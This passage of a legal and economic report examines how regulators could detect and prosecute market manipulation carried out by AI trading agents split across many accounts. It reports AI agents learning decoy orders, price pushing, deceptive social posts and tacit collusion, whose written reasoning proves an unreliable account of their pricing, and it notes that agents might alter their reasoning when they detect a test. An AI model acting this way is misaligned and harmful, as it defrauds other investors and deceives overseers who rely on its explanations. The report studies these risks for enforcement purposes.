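| Vasaikar, after correcting for bias | 0.34 | 8.7% |

Splitting purchases among accounts does not appear to change their total effect on the price. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) analysed 7.7 million large orders from institutional investors in US stocks. It tested whether the market responds to each order separately or only to the combined purchases minus sales, and the combined figure fitted best. If the market responded separately to 100 accounts that each bought 0.01% of the day's volume, each would move the price by 0.02%, and together they would move it by 2%. Because the market responds to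 the combined figure, they move it by 0.2%, the same as one account buying all the shares.

In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) tested this another way. They randomly shuffled the trader labels in the Tokyo data and treated consecutive purchases or sales with the same new label as one large order. These artificial orders moved prices according to the same curve as the real ones.

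Researchers still disagree about why the law holds, and *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes one recent explanation. The reason matters for detection because purchases that looked like those of 100 unrelated small investors might move prices less if prices rose only when other traders thought a large buyer knew something. The shuffling result counts against that view. But neither study examined accounts that were secretly working together, and the law describes an average over many orders rather than any single one.

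### Tests on the stock as a whole

A test on a stock as a whole adds up everyone's trades before looking for anything unusual. Like Lin and Yang's detector, it ignores account numbers, so it can detect a scheme split across accounts that tests of individual accounts miss.

Whether the total stands out depends on the period. Suppose that other trades average 100 shares and are equally likely to be purchases or sales:

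| Period | Typical imbalance by chance | Scheme's purchases | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10,000 shares | 10,000 shares | 1 |
| Half a minute | 360 shares | 2,000 shares | 5.6 |

Purchases spread over a whole day would be lost among the other trades, while a burst could stand out. The difference would be smaller in a real market, because large investors split up their own orders and so produce long runs of purchases or sales.

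How easily a push on prices can be detected also depends on the period over which it is measured. In a stock with 2% daily volatility, a 0.2% push is only a tenth of a normal day's movement. If it happened every day, an investigator would need about 900 days of prices before the average push reached three standard deviations. Bucci and colleagues' best formula explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily prices. Over one minute, however, the same stock normally moves about 0.1%, so a 0.2% push in the last minute before the close would be two standard deviations, and three such closes would provide the same level of evidence.

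Detection also depends on the choice of statistic. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) points out that volatility, turnover and the frequency of large losses all describe one period at a time. Shuffling the periods would leave these statistics unchanged, so they cannot reveal a pattern such as a price rise that reverses after the buying stops. Pearson found that pattern by comparing prices before and after Avalon's trades.

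Finding an unusual half-minute of trading can greatly shorten the list of suspects. In the example above, only about 13 other trades would occur during the burst, so the 100 scheme accounts would be among roughly 113 buyers. Investigators could look for links among those buyers instead of among a million customers. They would still have to rule out innocent causes, such as buyers reacting to the same news.

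### Cancelled orders and thin markets

The volume floor applies only to completed trades, so it doesn't limit spoofing. Decoy buy orders push the price up without trading, and cancelling them removes that pressure, as *Models for the impact of all order book events* (2011) explains. A test on the stock would have to include the whole order book, where splitting the orders doesn't hide their total either. But no law as well tested gives the minimum number of decoy shares needed to move the price by a given amount.

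In a thinly traded stock with a daily volume of 20,000 shares, 1% of volume is only 200 shares, or two per account. Thinly traded stocks are also often more volatile, which further reduces the number of shares needed. With 5% volatility, the formula gives only 32 shares for a 0.2% move. That figure is doubtful because it is 0.16% of the day's volume, near the bottom of the range in which Bucci and colleagues found the law held well. Their study also excluded highly illiquid stocks, and Sato and Kanazawa's covered only liquid ones.

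Ordinary investors also cause larger price swings in a thin stock, so a small push is harder to tell from normal trading. A large push may be easier to spot. A test on the stock could have picked out Patel's 11 minutes of alleged buying in AeroCentury no matter how many accounts he had used.

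## What the law counts as manipulation and as intent

Finding a hundred accounts that act together doesn't show that anyone broke the law. In the United States, manipulation depends mainly on intent, so the same trades can be lawful for one trader and criminal for another. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, regulators can bring a civil case by showing that orders were misleading or made a price artificial, usually without having to prove intent.

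### The US provisions

The SEC can choose among several overlapping provisions for stocks. The CFTC has its own provisions for commodities, futures and swaps (contracts that pay out according to something like an exchange rate).

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind in a civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(1) | Wash trades, and buy and sell orders matched in advance | Purpose of giving a false appearance of active trading |
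| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates activity or moves the price | Purpose of getting others to buy or sell |
| Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Deceptive or manipulative schemes in any security | Intent, or in most courts recklessness |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud in the sale of securities | Intent, or in most courts recklessness |
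| Securities Act, section 17(a)(3) | Practices that operate as a fraud on buyers | Negligence |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | Orders that the trader intends to cancel | Intent to cancel |
| Commodity Exchange Act, closing period | Disorderly trading while the market sets a settlement price | Recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulation based on fraud | Recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Creating an artificial price | Specific intent to do so |

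Section 9(a)(2), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, is worded very broadly. Dolgopolov, in *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in Securities Markets*, points out that, read literally, it covers almost any strategy of buying and selling in quick succession, because every trade creates activity and many move the price. But the section applies only if the trader acted to induce others to buy or sell. In 1941, the SEC's general counsel said that a sincere belief that a stock is too cheap is no defence for someone who buys it to push up the price and draw in other buyers.

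Rule 10b-5 prohibits any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with buying or selling a security (eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). It doesn't require a series of trades or an aim of inducing others to trade. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence isn't enough, but appeals courts have accepted recklessness. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is "very difficult to believe" the person was unaware of what they were doing.

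Section 17(a)(3) has the lowest standard of fault among the securities provisions. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC needs to show only negligence. But the section covers only fraud on buyers, so it applies more readily to a scheme that raises a price before selling than to one that lowers a price before buying. It is also unclear whether real trades can operate as a fraud when nobody meant to deceive.

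Securities law has no separate offence of spoofing, so the SEC relies on the general provisions. Futures law has one, and the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the agency applies it. The trader must have intended to cancel the order before it traded, and recklessness is not enough. The CFTC doesn't have to prove intent to manipulate, and a trader can be liable even if part of the order traded. Recklessness is enough to make a trader liable for disorderly trading around the close.

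Rule 180.2 is much harder to use. The CFTC must show that the trader could influence the price, specifically intended to make it artificial, and did so. It lost a case against the trading firm DRW in 2018 because it had not proved that the price was artificial, according to Shearman's *Following Bench Trial, Southern District Of New York Finds That CFTC Failed*. It would have the same difficulty proving that a push of a few cents, like the one in the running example, made the price artificial.

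The accounts in that example trade a stock, so the SEC's provisions apply. The CFTC's would apply if the agents traded futures, or moved a currency or commodity price to profit from a contract tied to it.

### When real trades become manipulation

US courts disagree about when real purchases and sales become manipulation. Four federal appeals court rulings support the view that a trader's intent can make such trades manipulative.

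In *ATSI v. Shaar Fund* (2007), a telecommunications company accused investors of selling its stock short (selling borrowed shares) to depress the price. The investors held preferred shares that they could convert into more ordinary shares if the price fell. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the claim because short selling isn't manipulative by itself, even in large volumes. But it wrote that scienter is sometimes the only thing that separates legitimate trading from manipulation.

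The same court relied on this idea in *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021). Investors alleged that the bank had bought futures knowing that its purchases would wipe out most of the value of notes it had sold them. The purchases could have been ordinary hedging (trades that reduce risk), but the court let the claim proceed because ordinary trades can be manipulative when the trader intends to manipulate the market.

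The conduct in *Koch v. SEC* (2015), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, was closer to a low-intensity scheme. An investment adviser had bought thinly traded bank shares just before the close to raise their closing prices. The court upheld the finding of manipulation and said that manipulative conduct only has to be intentional to be illegal.

Avalon challenged this approach after its trial, objecting to the jury instruction that intent may be all that distinguishes legitimate from manipulative trading. It also argued that the SEC should have had to prove that false information had an artificial effect on the market. The Second Circuit rejected both arguments in *SEC v. Vali Mgmt. Partners* (2022) and said it had never required proof of such an effect. The ruling helps the SEC with small schemes because the agency doesn't have to isolate a tiny price change from the stock's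 other movements.

In the case against Avalon, the jury had to find both intent and an act that sent a false price signal or gave a false impression of supply and demand, so hoping that a price would move was not enough. The appeal ruling is a summary order, which is not binding in later cases, but it follows earlier decisions that are binding.

### Courts that require something more

Other rulings require deception beyond the trades themselves. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), a lender sold a company's shares short before exchanging its loan for shares at a price tied to the market. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that such short sales are lawful, even if they lower the price and benefit the seller, unless the seller also puts false information into the market or creates a false impression of supply and demand.

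In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the Second Circuit doubted whether buying shares solely to raise their price could be a crime. It overturned the trader's conviction because the evidence didn't prove he had even that purpose. Dolgopolov notes that courts remain divided and that it is still unclear which combinations of real orders are illegal.

The disagreement may matter less when one operator buys through many accounts. If the operator used 100 accounts to make the purchases look like those of 100 unrelated investors, the disguise could itself be the deception that the Third Circuit requires. Someone who openly bought the same 10,000 shares through one account would have a better defence.

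The use of a recklessness standard is also disputed. Yeres, Houck and Stuart (2019) argue in *A Bridge Too Far* that the CFTC went beyond what Congress intended when it applied Rule 180.1's recklessness standard to open-market trades, and that specific intent has long protected innocent traders. The argument has some force, because if intent is the only difference between a lawful trade and an unlawful one, it is hard to say what a reckless trader has done wrong. A possible answer is that the trader ignored an obvious risk of misleading others, but courts have had little occasion to apply that to software.

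### What makes it a crime

In December 2017, the hedge fund manager Neil Phillips held an option that would pay his fund $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand. Early on 26 December, when few people were trading, he told a banker to sell dollars until the rate dropped below that level. The banker sold $725 million in less than an hour, and the rate fell from about 12.58 to 12.499. All of the trades were real, but a jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Phillips* (2025).

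Phillips argued that he also had a legitimate reason to buy rand and that manipulation had to be his only purpose. The court disagreed. Under the trial judge's instructions, his trades were manipulative unless he would have made them at the same time and in the same way for the legitimate purpose, without the intent to mislead. As in Avalon's civil case, the authorities did not have to prove that the price was artificial.

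The court also discussed iceberg orders, in which traders split a large order into a series of small ones to hide its size. Splitting an order to conceal a trading plan is not a crime, so prosecutors would need separate evidence of fraudulent intent. Showing that 100 small orders came from one person would not be enough for a conviction.

Prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, while in a civil case the SEC or CFTC only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Criminal cases under the Exchange Act, and under Rule 180.1 for futures and swaps, also require proof that the defendant acted wilfully. In Phillips's trial, this meant "with a purpose to disobey or disregard the law", so an honest belief that the trades were proper would have been a defence. For spoofing in futures, Title 7 of the U.S. Code instead requires a knowing violation and sets a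 maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum under the Exchange Act is 20 years in prison and, for an individual, a $5 million fine.

Beville and Rahill (2025), in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, consider criminal manipulation extremely difficult to prove, especially when the effect on the price is brief or mixed up with other trading ("micromanipulation"), or when the manipulation is carried out through trades alone. A distributed, low-intensity scheme could easily involve both.

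The law also has limits abroad, though the court in *Phillips* interpreted it broadly. Phillips is British, was in South Africa at the time, and used a banker in Singapore. The court held that US law applied because two US-based institutions had obligations to pay out on the option. In April 2026, his lawyers (Hecker Fink, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that conclusion and to decide whether a prosecution can be based on currency trades that the Commodity Exchange Act excludes.

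### Many small trades as one scheme

Section 9(a)(2) is well suited to a scheme split into small trades. It covers a "series of transactions" that a person carries out "alone or with 1 or more other persons". It sets no minimum size for a trade or a price change, and no single trade has to be wrongful. If one person directs 100 accounts that each buy 100 shares, the SEC can treat the purchases as one series and ask what the person wanted them to achieve together.

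A sale between two nominee accounts can be a wash trade if both have the same beneficial owner. If the owners are different, the rule on matched orders can apply instead. It covers anyone who enters an order to create a false appearance of activity, knowing that someone has entered or will enter an opposite order of about the same size, time and price. Two agents that happen to trade with each other would not meet this test.

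Defendants will still try to split a scheme into innocent parts. Avalon's expert Haim Bodek did this with the firm's layering, and Judge Cote excluded his testimony. The appeals court upheld her decision but said it might not have excluded all of the testimony itself, so another judge could let jurors hear a similar argument.

The number of trades also affects the penalty. The statutes set a maximum for each violation but don't define a violation. In Avalon's case, Cote thought that one penalty for each of the two schemes would be far too little to deter others, but that counting each of the millions of transactions would produce a "staggering" sum. Judges therefore have a lot of discretion when a scheme consists of many tiny trades.

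### How the law reaches an organiser

An organiser can be liable without placing the orders. Sections 9(a) and 10(b) apply to people who act "directly or indirectly", and section 20(b) of the Exchange Act makes it illegal to do through another person what would be illegal to do oneself. The CFTC likewise holds that, under Rule 180.2, using a broker to carry out manipulative trades is no defence. If the organiser uses software instead of traders, a court could treat the orders as the organiser's own.

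Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to another person's violation is also liable under section 20(e). A nominee who lends an account to a manipulator despite obvious signs of fraud could fall under this section. Under section 20(a), a person who controls a violator is liable unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The Avalon jury found Fayyer and Pustelnik liable under section 20(e), and found both men and the firm liable as control persons.

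These two sections apply only when another *person* has committed a violation, and software is not a legal person. An operator therefore can't be liable under them for aiding or controlling an AI agent. The SEC would have to show that the operator committed the violation, with the required state of mind.

In a company, one employee may set an agent's goal while another reads the broker's warnings. Courts disagree about whether they can combine what different employees knew to establish the company's scienter. When the CFTC adopted its rules in 2011, it declined to rule out this theory, partly because the theory encourages firms to share information internally. The CFTC also refused a request to set special standards for automated trading, but said that a failure to supervise could be evidence of a violation.

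### The EU and UK test

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation first defines manipulation by its effect. Under Article 12, a person manipulates the market if their trade, order or other behaviour gives a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, holds a price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to do either. The article mentions algorithmic trading.

To have a complete defence under the text of the regulation, traders must show both that they had a legitimate reason and that they followed a market practice the regulator has accepted. The regulation's list of warning signs includes trading that makes up a significant share of volume, positions that a trader soon reverses, and orders that change the best price before the trader cancels them.

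The UK kept these rules after Brexit. Its courts had already rejected a general requirement of intent under an earlier law. In *Winterflood Securities v. FSA* (2010), a dealer and two of its traders argued that the regulator had to prove they meant to distort the market, and the Court of Appeal disagreed.

Intent still matters in parts of both systems. EU law requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional, and the UK's main criminal offence requires an intention to create a false or misleading impression. Fault may also affect civil penalties, depending on national rules and the regulator, so the same conduct could lead to different results in different EU countries.

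The effect-based test doesn't require proof of intent, but a regulator must still decide whose behaviour an AI agent's orders represent and whether real trades gave a misleading signal. Azzutti (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* that reinforcement-learning agents could manipulate markets or tacitly collude whether or not a human specifically intended it. He finds significant gaps in the EU rules, including in the definition of manipulation and in enforcement.

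### Tacit collusion and competition law

Competition law generally requires an agreement or some form of contact, which agents that coordinate without a plan may lack. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court wrote in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. In *Twombly* (2007), it held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, since rivals who watch one another may act alike without one.

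EU law also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement. But in the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's top court held that similar conduct proves such a practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Competitors are allowed to adapt intelligently to what others do. In the price-trigger strategy that Dou and colleagues observed, agents respond only to past prices and profits. That strategy would therefore probably be lawful under both systems if the agents' owners had no contact.

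The contact can take place through shared software. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies used a common booking system whose operator sent them a message about limiting discounts. The EU court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. Investors who received a message that their agents would all buy together might be in a similar position. Merely choosing the same agent is much weaker evidence. In 2025, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, though the plaintiffs had by then dropped their argument that the hotels had agreed with one another.

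In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that securities regulation can displace competition law where the two would clearly conflict. Someone who lost money to colluding trading agents in US stock markets might therefore be unable to sue under competition law, even with evidence of an agreement.

Securities law doesn't require an agreement to prove manipulation, since one person can manipulate a market alone. The planning agents described earlier pushed up a price to attract trend followers, which section 9(a)(2) prohibits when people do it on purpose. Simple restraint in trading is different, because it doesn't obviously create a false impression of supply or demand.

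### Applying the rules to the three variants

This table assumes investigators have proved who deployed the agents and what the deployers asked for. It includes futures spoofing law for comparison, as though the agents traded futures.

| Rule | Instructed case | Profit-goal case | Separate-owners case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(2) | Clear | Doubtful | Absent |
| Rule 10b-5 | Clear | Doubtful | Absent |
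| Section 17(a)(3) | Clear if the scheme defrauds buyers | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Futures spoofing | Clear if the agents place decoys | Doubtful | Absent |
| EU and UK civil rules | Clear | Likely if the orders mislead | Doubtful |
| Competition law | Absent | Absent | Absent without an agreement |

When the operator instructed the agents to manipulate the market, the main legal uncertainty is whether real trades count as manipulation in courts that follow *Colkitt*. The operator might argue there that no deception occurred beyond the purchases. Competition law adds nothing, because a single operator can't conspire with their own accounts.

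The hardest case under US law is the one in which the operator gives the agents a profit goal, because wanting profit is not the same as intending to deceive. If the agents learn to place decoy orders, the operator may never have intended to cancel any order or induce anyone to trade. According to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, spoofing cases always require proof that the individual intended to cancel the order before execution. A court would have to extend the law to treat an agent's plan as the operator's intention.

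The SEC has a better chance under Rule 10b-5, because recklessness may be enough. An operator who knew that the agents could learn to manipulate, gave them 100 accounts and did nothing to check their trading would be more exposed to liability than one who set sensible limits. If the operator then received a warning and left the agents running, the case would look more like one in which the operator had told them to manipulate the market. The SEC could also argue negligence under section 17(a)(3). Wilfulness would be very hard to prove against an operator who had no idea what the agents were doing.

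In the EU and UK, the same operator could be liable for decoys that sent a misleading signal, even if it didn't foresee them. Liability for real purchases is less certain. At 1% of daily volume, the purchases may not look significant, but the regulator could point to a burst in which they made up most of the trading and to a quick sale afterwards.

When the accounts have separate owners, US law has no obvious person to hold liable. Each owner made one small purchase and didn't act "with" the other 99 in any ordinary sense. No one directed the combined purchases, so no one had a purpose for them. The EU and UK rules also concern a person's own behaviour. A real order for 100 shares truthfully shows that someone wants 100 shares, even if the combined effect of all the orders misleads the market. Decoy orders would be harder to defend, but one cancelled order for 20 shares may be too small to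 mislead anyone.

The developer could be liable under US law if it designed the product to manipulate prices through its customers. Without that intention, it can't be liable for aiding its customers, because none of them has committed a violation. A developer that discovered the pattern and kept selling the product unchanged might be reckless, but the SEC would still have to show that supplying the software was itself a manipulative scheme by the developer.

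## How intent is proved when software chose the trades

Courts can't observe what a trader was thinking, so they infer intent from messages, testimony, records and the trades themselves. US authorities have done this for automated trading, but in cases where people had designed the strategy.

### Athena's last two seconds

Athena Capital Research, a New York firm that managed about $40 million, traded around Nasdaq's closing auction, which fills orders at a single closing price. Ten minutes before the close, Nasdaq starts announcing which stocks have more auction orders to buy than to sell, or the reverse. As Carberry, Little and Pell (2014) explain in *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*, Athena placed auction orders to fill these gaps and took the opposite position in ordinary trading before the close.

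Suppose a stock has more buyers than sellers in the auction, and Athena offers to sell 10,000 shares there. It buys 8,000 shares at $20.00 over the next few minutes. In the last two seconds, it buys the other 2,000 fast enough to push the price to $20.04. If the auction price is also $20.04, Athena makes $320 more on the first 8,000 shares than it would have at $20.00.

Athena called its last-second trading program Gravy. According to the SEC (2014), from June to December 2009 the firm's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the final seconds. Other algorithms, called Collars, gave its auction orders priority, and over 98% of them were at least partly successful.

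All of these trades were real, so the SEC relied on internal emails to show their purpose. Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014) quotes several. On one occasion, Gravy had bought only about a quarter of its target and the price had not moved. A manager wrote to a colleague and the chief technology officer, "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". The manager treated the unchanged price as a failure, though an ordinary buyer would have welcomed it.

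Nasdaq later sent an automated alert saying it would report suspicious orders near the close. The technology officer forwarded it to two managers with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose", and the trading continued. The SEC also found that Athena kept its orders large enough to move prices but small enough to avoid regulators' attention. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested this evidence.

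### Coscia's decoy program

A jury did test similar evidence against Michael Coscia, a futures trader who commissioned two programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one example that Judge Ripple describes in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a program sold five copper contracts while showing large buy orders. It then showed sell orders for 184 contracts and bought five back at a lower price. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

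The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as part of a large order traded or the small orders traded in full. The programs did nothing similar to keep the small orders from trading. When the CFTC asked Coscia about this difference in a deposition, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

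The trading statistics fitted Park's account:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders that traded in Chicago | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing concrete set him apart. Judge Ripple answered that lawful traders cancel orders in response to events after they place them, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to trade. He wrote that "no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing", but that the evidence as a whole allowed the jury to find intent. At oral argument, he had pointed to Park's testimony as critical, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown*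 (2017). The appeals court upheld the conviction and the three-year prison sentence.

In both cases, people told someone else what effect they wanted from the code, and the statistics then showed that the code had produced it. A learning agent could produce equally lopsided statistics even if no one had asked for a decoy.

Splitting the orders would also make some of these statistics less useful. If all 100 accounts in the running example place orders for 20 shares, investigators can't compare large orders with small ones. They would have to compare accounts instead, and show that 85 almost never trade while the other 15 usually do.

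### Azzutti's four scenarios

Azzutti distinguishes four ways AI trading can lead to manipulation, which differ in how much humans are involved. The examples and the last column apply his categories to the cases discussed so far.

| Scenario | Example | Who might have intent |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious misuse by humans | The instructed case | The operator |
| AI as a victim | Someone plants a fake report that sets off other people's agents | Whoever planted the report |
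| Traditional unintended consequences | A coding error makes a program enter and cancel orders repeatedly | Nobody, unless someone notices and leaves it running |
| Autonomous misconduct by AI | The profit-goal case | Nobody at first, but perhaps the operator later |

Autonomous misconduct can extend beyond trades. Ren and colleagues cite a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning agent controlled a language model that posted on an artificial social media feed. The agent learned to manipulate a trader that followed the mood of the posts, raising its own profit by about 50%. In a real market, false posts would be clearer evidence of deception than trades alone, but they still wouldn't show that the operator knew about them.

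The case where the agents have separate owners doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. Each agent's trading may be harmless by itself, and Azzutti discusses tacit collusion separately.

### What the operator asked for and knew

An instruction to make a profit is weak evidence of intent to manipulate, because nearly every investor wants a profit. The operator's other choices can be stronger evidence. An operator might reward the agents for their combined profit, put the accounts in other people's names, or allow trading only in the last minute before the close while holding a contract tied to the closing price. Each choice could have an innocent reason, but together they might help prove intent in court, as Coscia's one-sided cancellation rules did.

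Tests run before an agent's release can show what its operator knew at the time. In a simulation, Barr and colleagues' learner lost money on trades that moved a benchmark, which revealed its strategy. An operator who saw a similar result and released the agent anyway would struggle to argue that the manipulation was unexpected.

What an operator could learn from testing an agent depends on the type of test. Many traders test a strategy on past prices, which don't respond to the new orders. Such a test can't show a profit from moving the price, so an operator could honestly see nothing wrong. A simulator in which other traders react to the agent could reveal that profit. Ren and colleagues note that EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, which should leave records for investigators, but an individual running agents from home may have none.

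An operator might avoid testing its agents so that it doesn't learn whether they manipulate the market. The recklessness standard in civil cases partly addresses this, since a court could find that the danger was too obvious to ignore. But obvious danger would be harder to prove for an off-the-shelf agent with no history of manipulation than for one the operator had trained to trade in large volumes.

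Warnings help establish when the operator learned of the problem. The Nasdaq alert to Athena contained no accusation, and the reply was more damaging than the alert. In the profit-goal case, the operator might learn little from a broker's warning about one 20-share order. A warning that 85 accounts keep cancelling orders just after 15 others sell would be much harder to dismiss.

Continued use of the agents can be evidence of intent even without a warning. An operator may have a dashboard that shows which accounts make money and how. If records show that the operator checked it every day, kept funding accounts that never earned anything and raised the agents' trading limits, a court could infer that the operator understood the scheme. Athena's managers similarly watched Gravy's results and adjusted its size.

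### Can the agent's reasoning prove intent?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may look like evidence for or against intent. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how far it can be trusted by having nine models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw its total profit and the previous prices that it and its rivals had set. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

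The researchers measured collusion on a scale like the one Dou and colleagues used, from 0 (competitive profit) to 1 (a perfect cartel's profit). They then compared the agents' reasoning with their behaviour in two ways.

In one comparison, where two sellers competed, Lee and Park used another model to extract claims about influences from the reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects my profit". They checked these claims against statistical tests of which variables helped to predict others. A match score of 1 means that the stated and measured influences were identical.

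| Model | Collusion with two sellers | Collusion with three sellers | Match score with two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately but still kept prices above the competitive level. Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most, yet its match score was almost the same as that of Llama, which cut its prices so far that it did much worse than an ordinary competitor. A model's match score therefore doesn't show whether it colluded. Across all nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between match score and collusion.

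The researchers also checked whether each agent's prices fitted its stated intent, which they classified from its language as competitive, cooperative or neutral. Sonnet 4.5 wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, so someone who read its reasoning could have spotted the coordination, even though its account of what influenced its prices was unreliable. Lee and Park conclude that regulators can't rely on the reasoning alone and still have to examine the prices.

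The study has some weaknesses as evidence about trading. It used simulated product markets, models from 2024 and 2025, and only six to ten runs per model in each market. Sonnet 4.5's poor match score may be partly an artefact of stable prices. In one three-seller run, its prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds, and statistical tests can detect few influences on prices that barely change. The measure of cooperation is also crude, since it counts any price clearly above the rival's last one as cooperative.

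Other research also suggests that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. Lee and Park cite an experiment in which researchers slipped hints into questions, and models that used the hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. According to Ren and colleagues, training a model on trading rewards also shapes the reasoning it writes, so the text isn't a record of how it decided. *ReguSim* (2026), a simulated market with automatic rule checks, separates what an agent writes from the orders it attempts, because an agent may cite a restriction correctly and then break it.

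Ren and colleagues rank five kinds of evidence by reliability. They place an agent's reasoning last, below internal logs, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model, and outside records such as broker statements. More reliable evidence isn't necessarily more relevant to intent. For example, a broker statement can prove that an account bought 100 shares, but not why.

An agent's written reasoning can still be useful in court if investigators treat it as a claim to check. If an agent wrote that it bought because of good earnings, investigators could rerun it without the earnings report and see whether it still buys. Lee and Park similarly suggest testing how an agent responds to hypothetical moves by its rivals, but they caution that an agent might change its reasoning if it detects the test.

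The text may be most useful as evidence of what the operator knew. If an agent repeatedly wrote that it was placing orders to create false demand, and the operator read this and did nothing, the operator had notice of a possible scheme, even if the text did not accurately describe how the agent chose its orders. If nobody read the text, it is not evidence of the operator's state of mind.

### Whether software can have a purpose

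Software isn't a legal person, so an agent's purpose can't by itself make anyone liable. But that purpose could help a court decide what the orders were for, particularly when the trades are real and each could have an innocent explanation.

Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intent that don't require a mind. In simplified form, one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018 treats an agent as having chosen an action *a* to affect an outcome *O* if

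U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed at o)

Here *U* is the expected value to the agent, *o* is the outcome *a* would bring about, and *a′* is another available action. In words, if the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent could do at least as well by doing something else.

In the earlier benchmark example, an agent lost $26 on share trades and gained $160 on a contract, for a net profit of $134. If the benchmark were going to reach the same level anyway, the agent could skip the share trades and make $160, so by this definition it bought the shares to move the benchmark. A pension fund that needed the same 800 shares would still have to buy them, so the definition separates two traders whose order records look the same.

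This resembles the test in the Phillips case, where the jury had to consider whether he would have made the same trades for a legitimate purpose. But the formal definition has several limits as a legal test:

- It requires knowing what the agent values and what it expects to happen. A Q-learning agent has a reward written in its code, but its table contains no separate forecast of the benchmark. Investigators might have to retrain it in a market where it can't move the benchmark and see whether it still learns the losing trades. A language model has no written reward to consult when it trades, so they would have to infer its goals from many reruns.
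- It covers lawful behaviour. An investor who splits a large purchase to avoid raising the price also acts to affect the price, and courts allow that. A further test would have to identify deception.
- The answer can depend on which alternative actions the investigator includes.
- It describes the agent's purpose, not the operator's.

The last limit is the most serious for a prosecutor, because even conclusive proof that an agent placed orders to mislead others would not establish whether any person wanted or expected it to do so.

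### Conversations with AI as evidence

*United States v. Heppner* raises the related question of whether a defendant can keep conversations with an AI model from prosecutors. In 2025, a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. He had used Claude to outline possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation.

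In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude is not a lawyer, and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' conversations to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't told him to use Claude, and Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if they had.

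The protection for lawyers' preparatory work didn't apply either, because the documents neither came from his lawyers nor reflected their strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier ruling in the same district that extended this protection to material no lawyer had requested. His decision doesn't bind other courts, and he said the question was new nationwide.

The ruling is about access to the documents. Rakoff did not decide what Claude's statements could prove, or whether an agent's reasoning can show its user's intent. The case also did not involve automated trading.

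Under its reasoning, the operator in the running example would still find it hard to withhold ordinary instructions to a trading agent as privileged. It would probably also be hard to withhold the agent's explanation of its past trades if the operator asked for it after receiving a subpoena, without a lawyer's direction. Investigators should give such an explanation less weight than a log from the time of the trades, because the agent could produce a reason that played no part in them.

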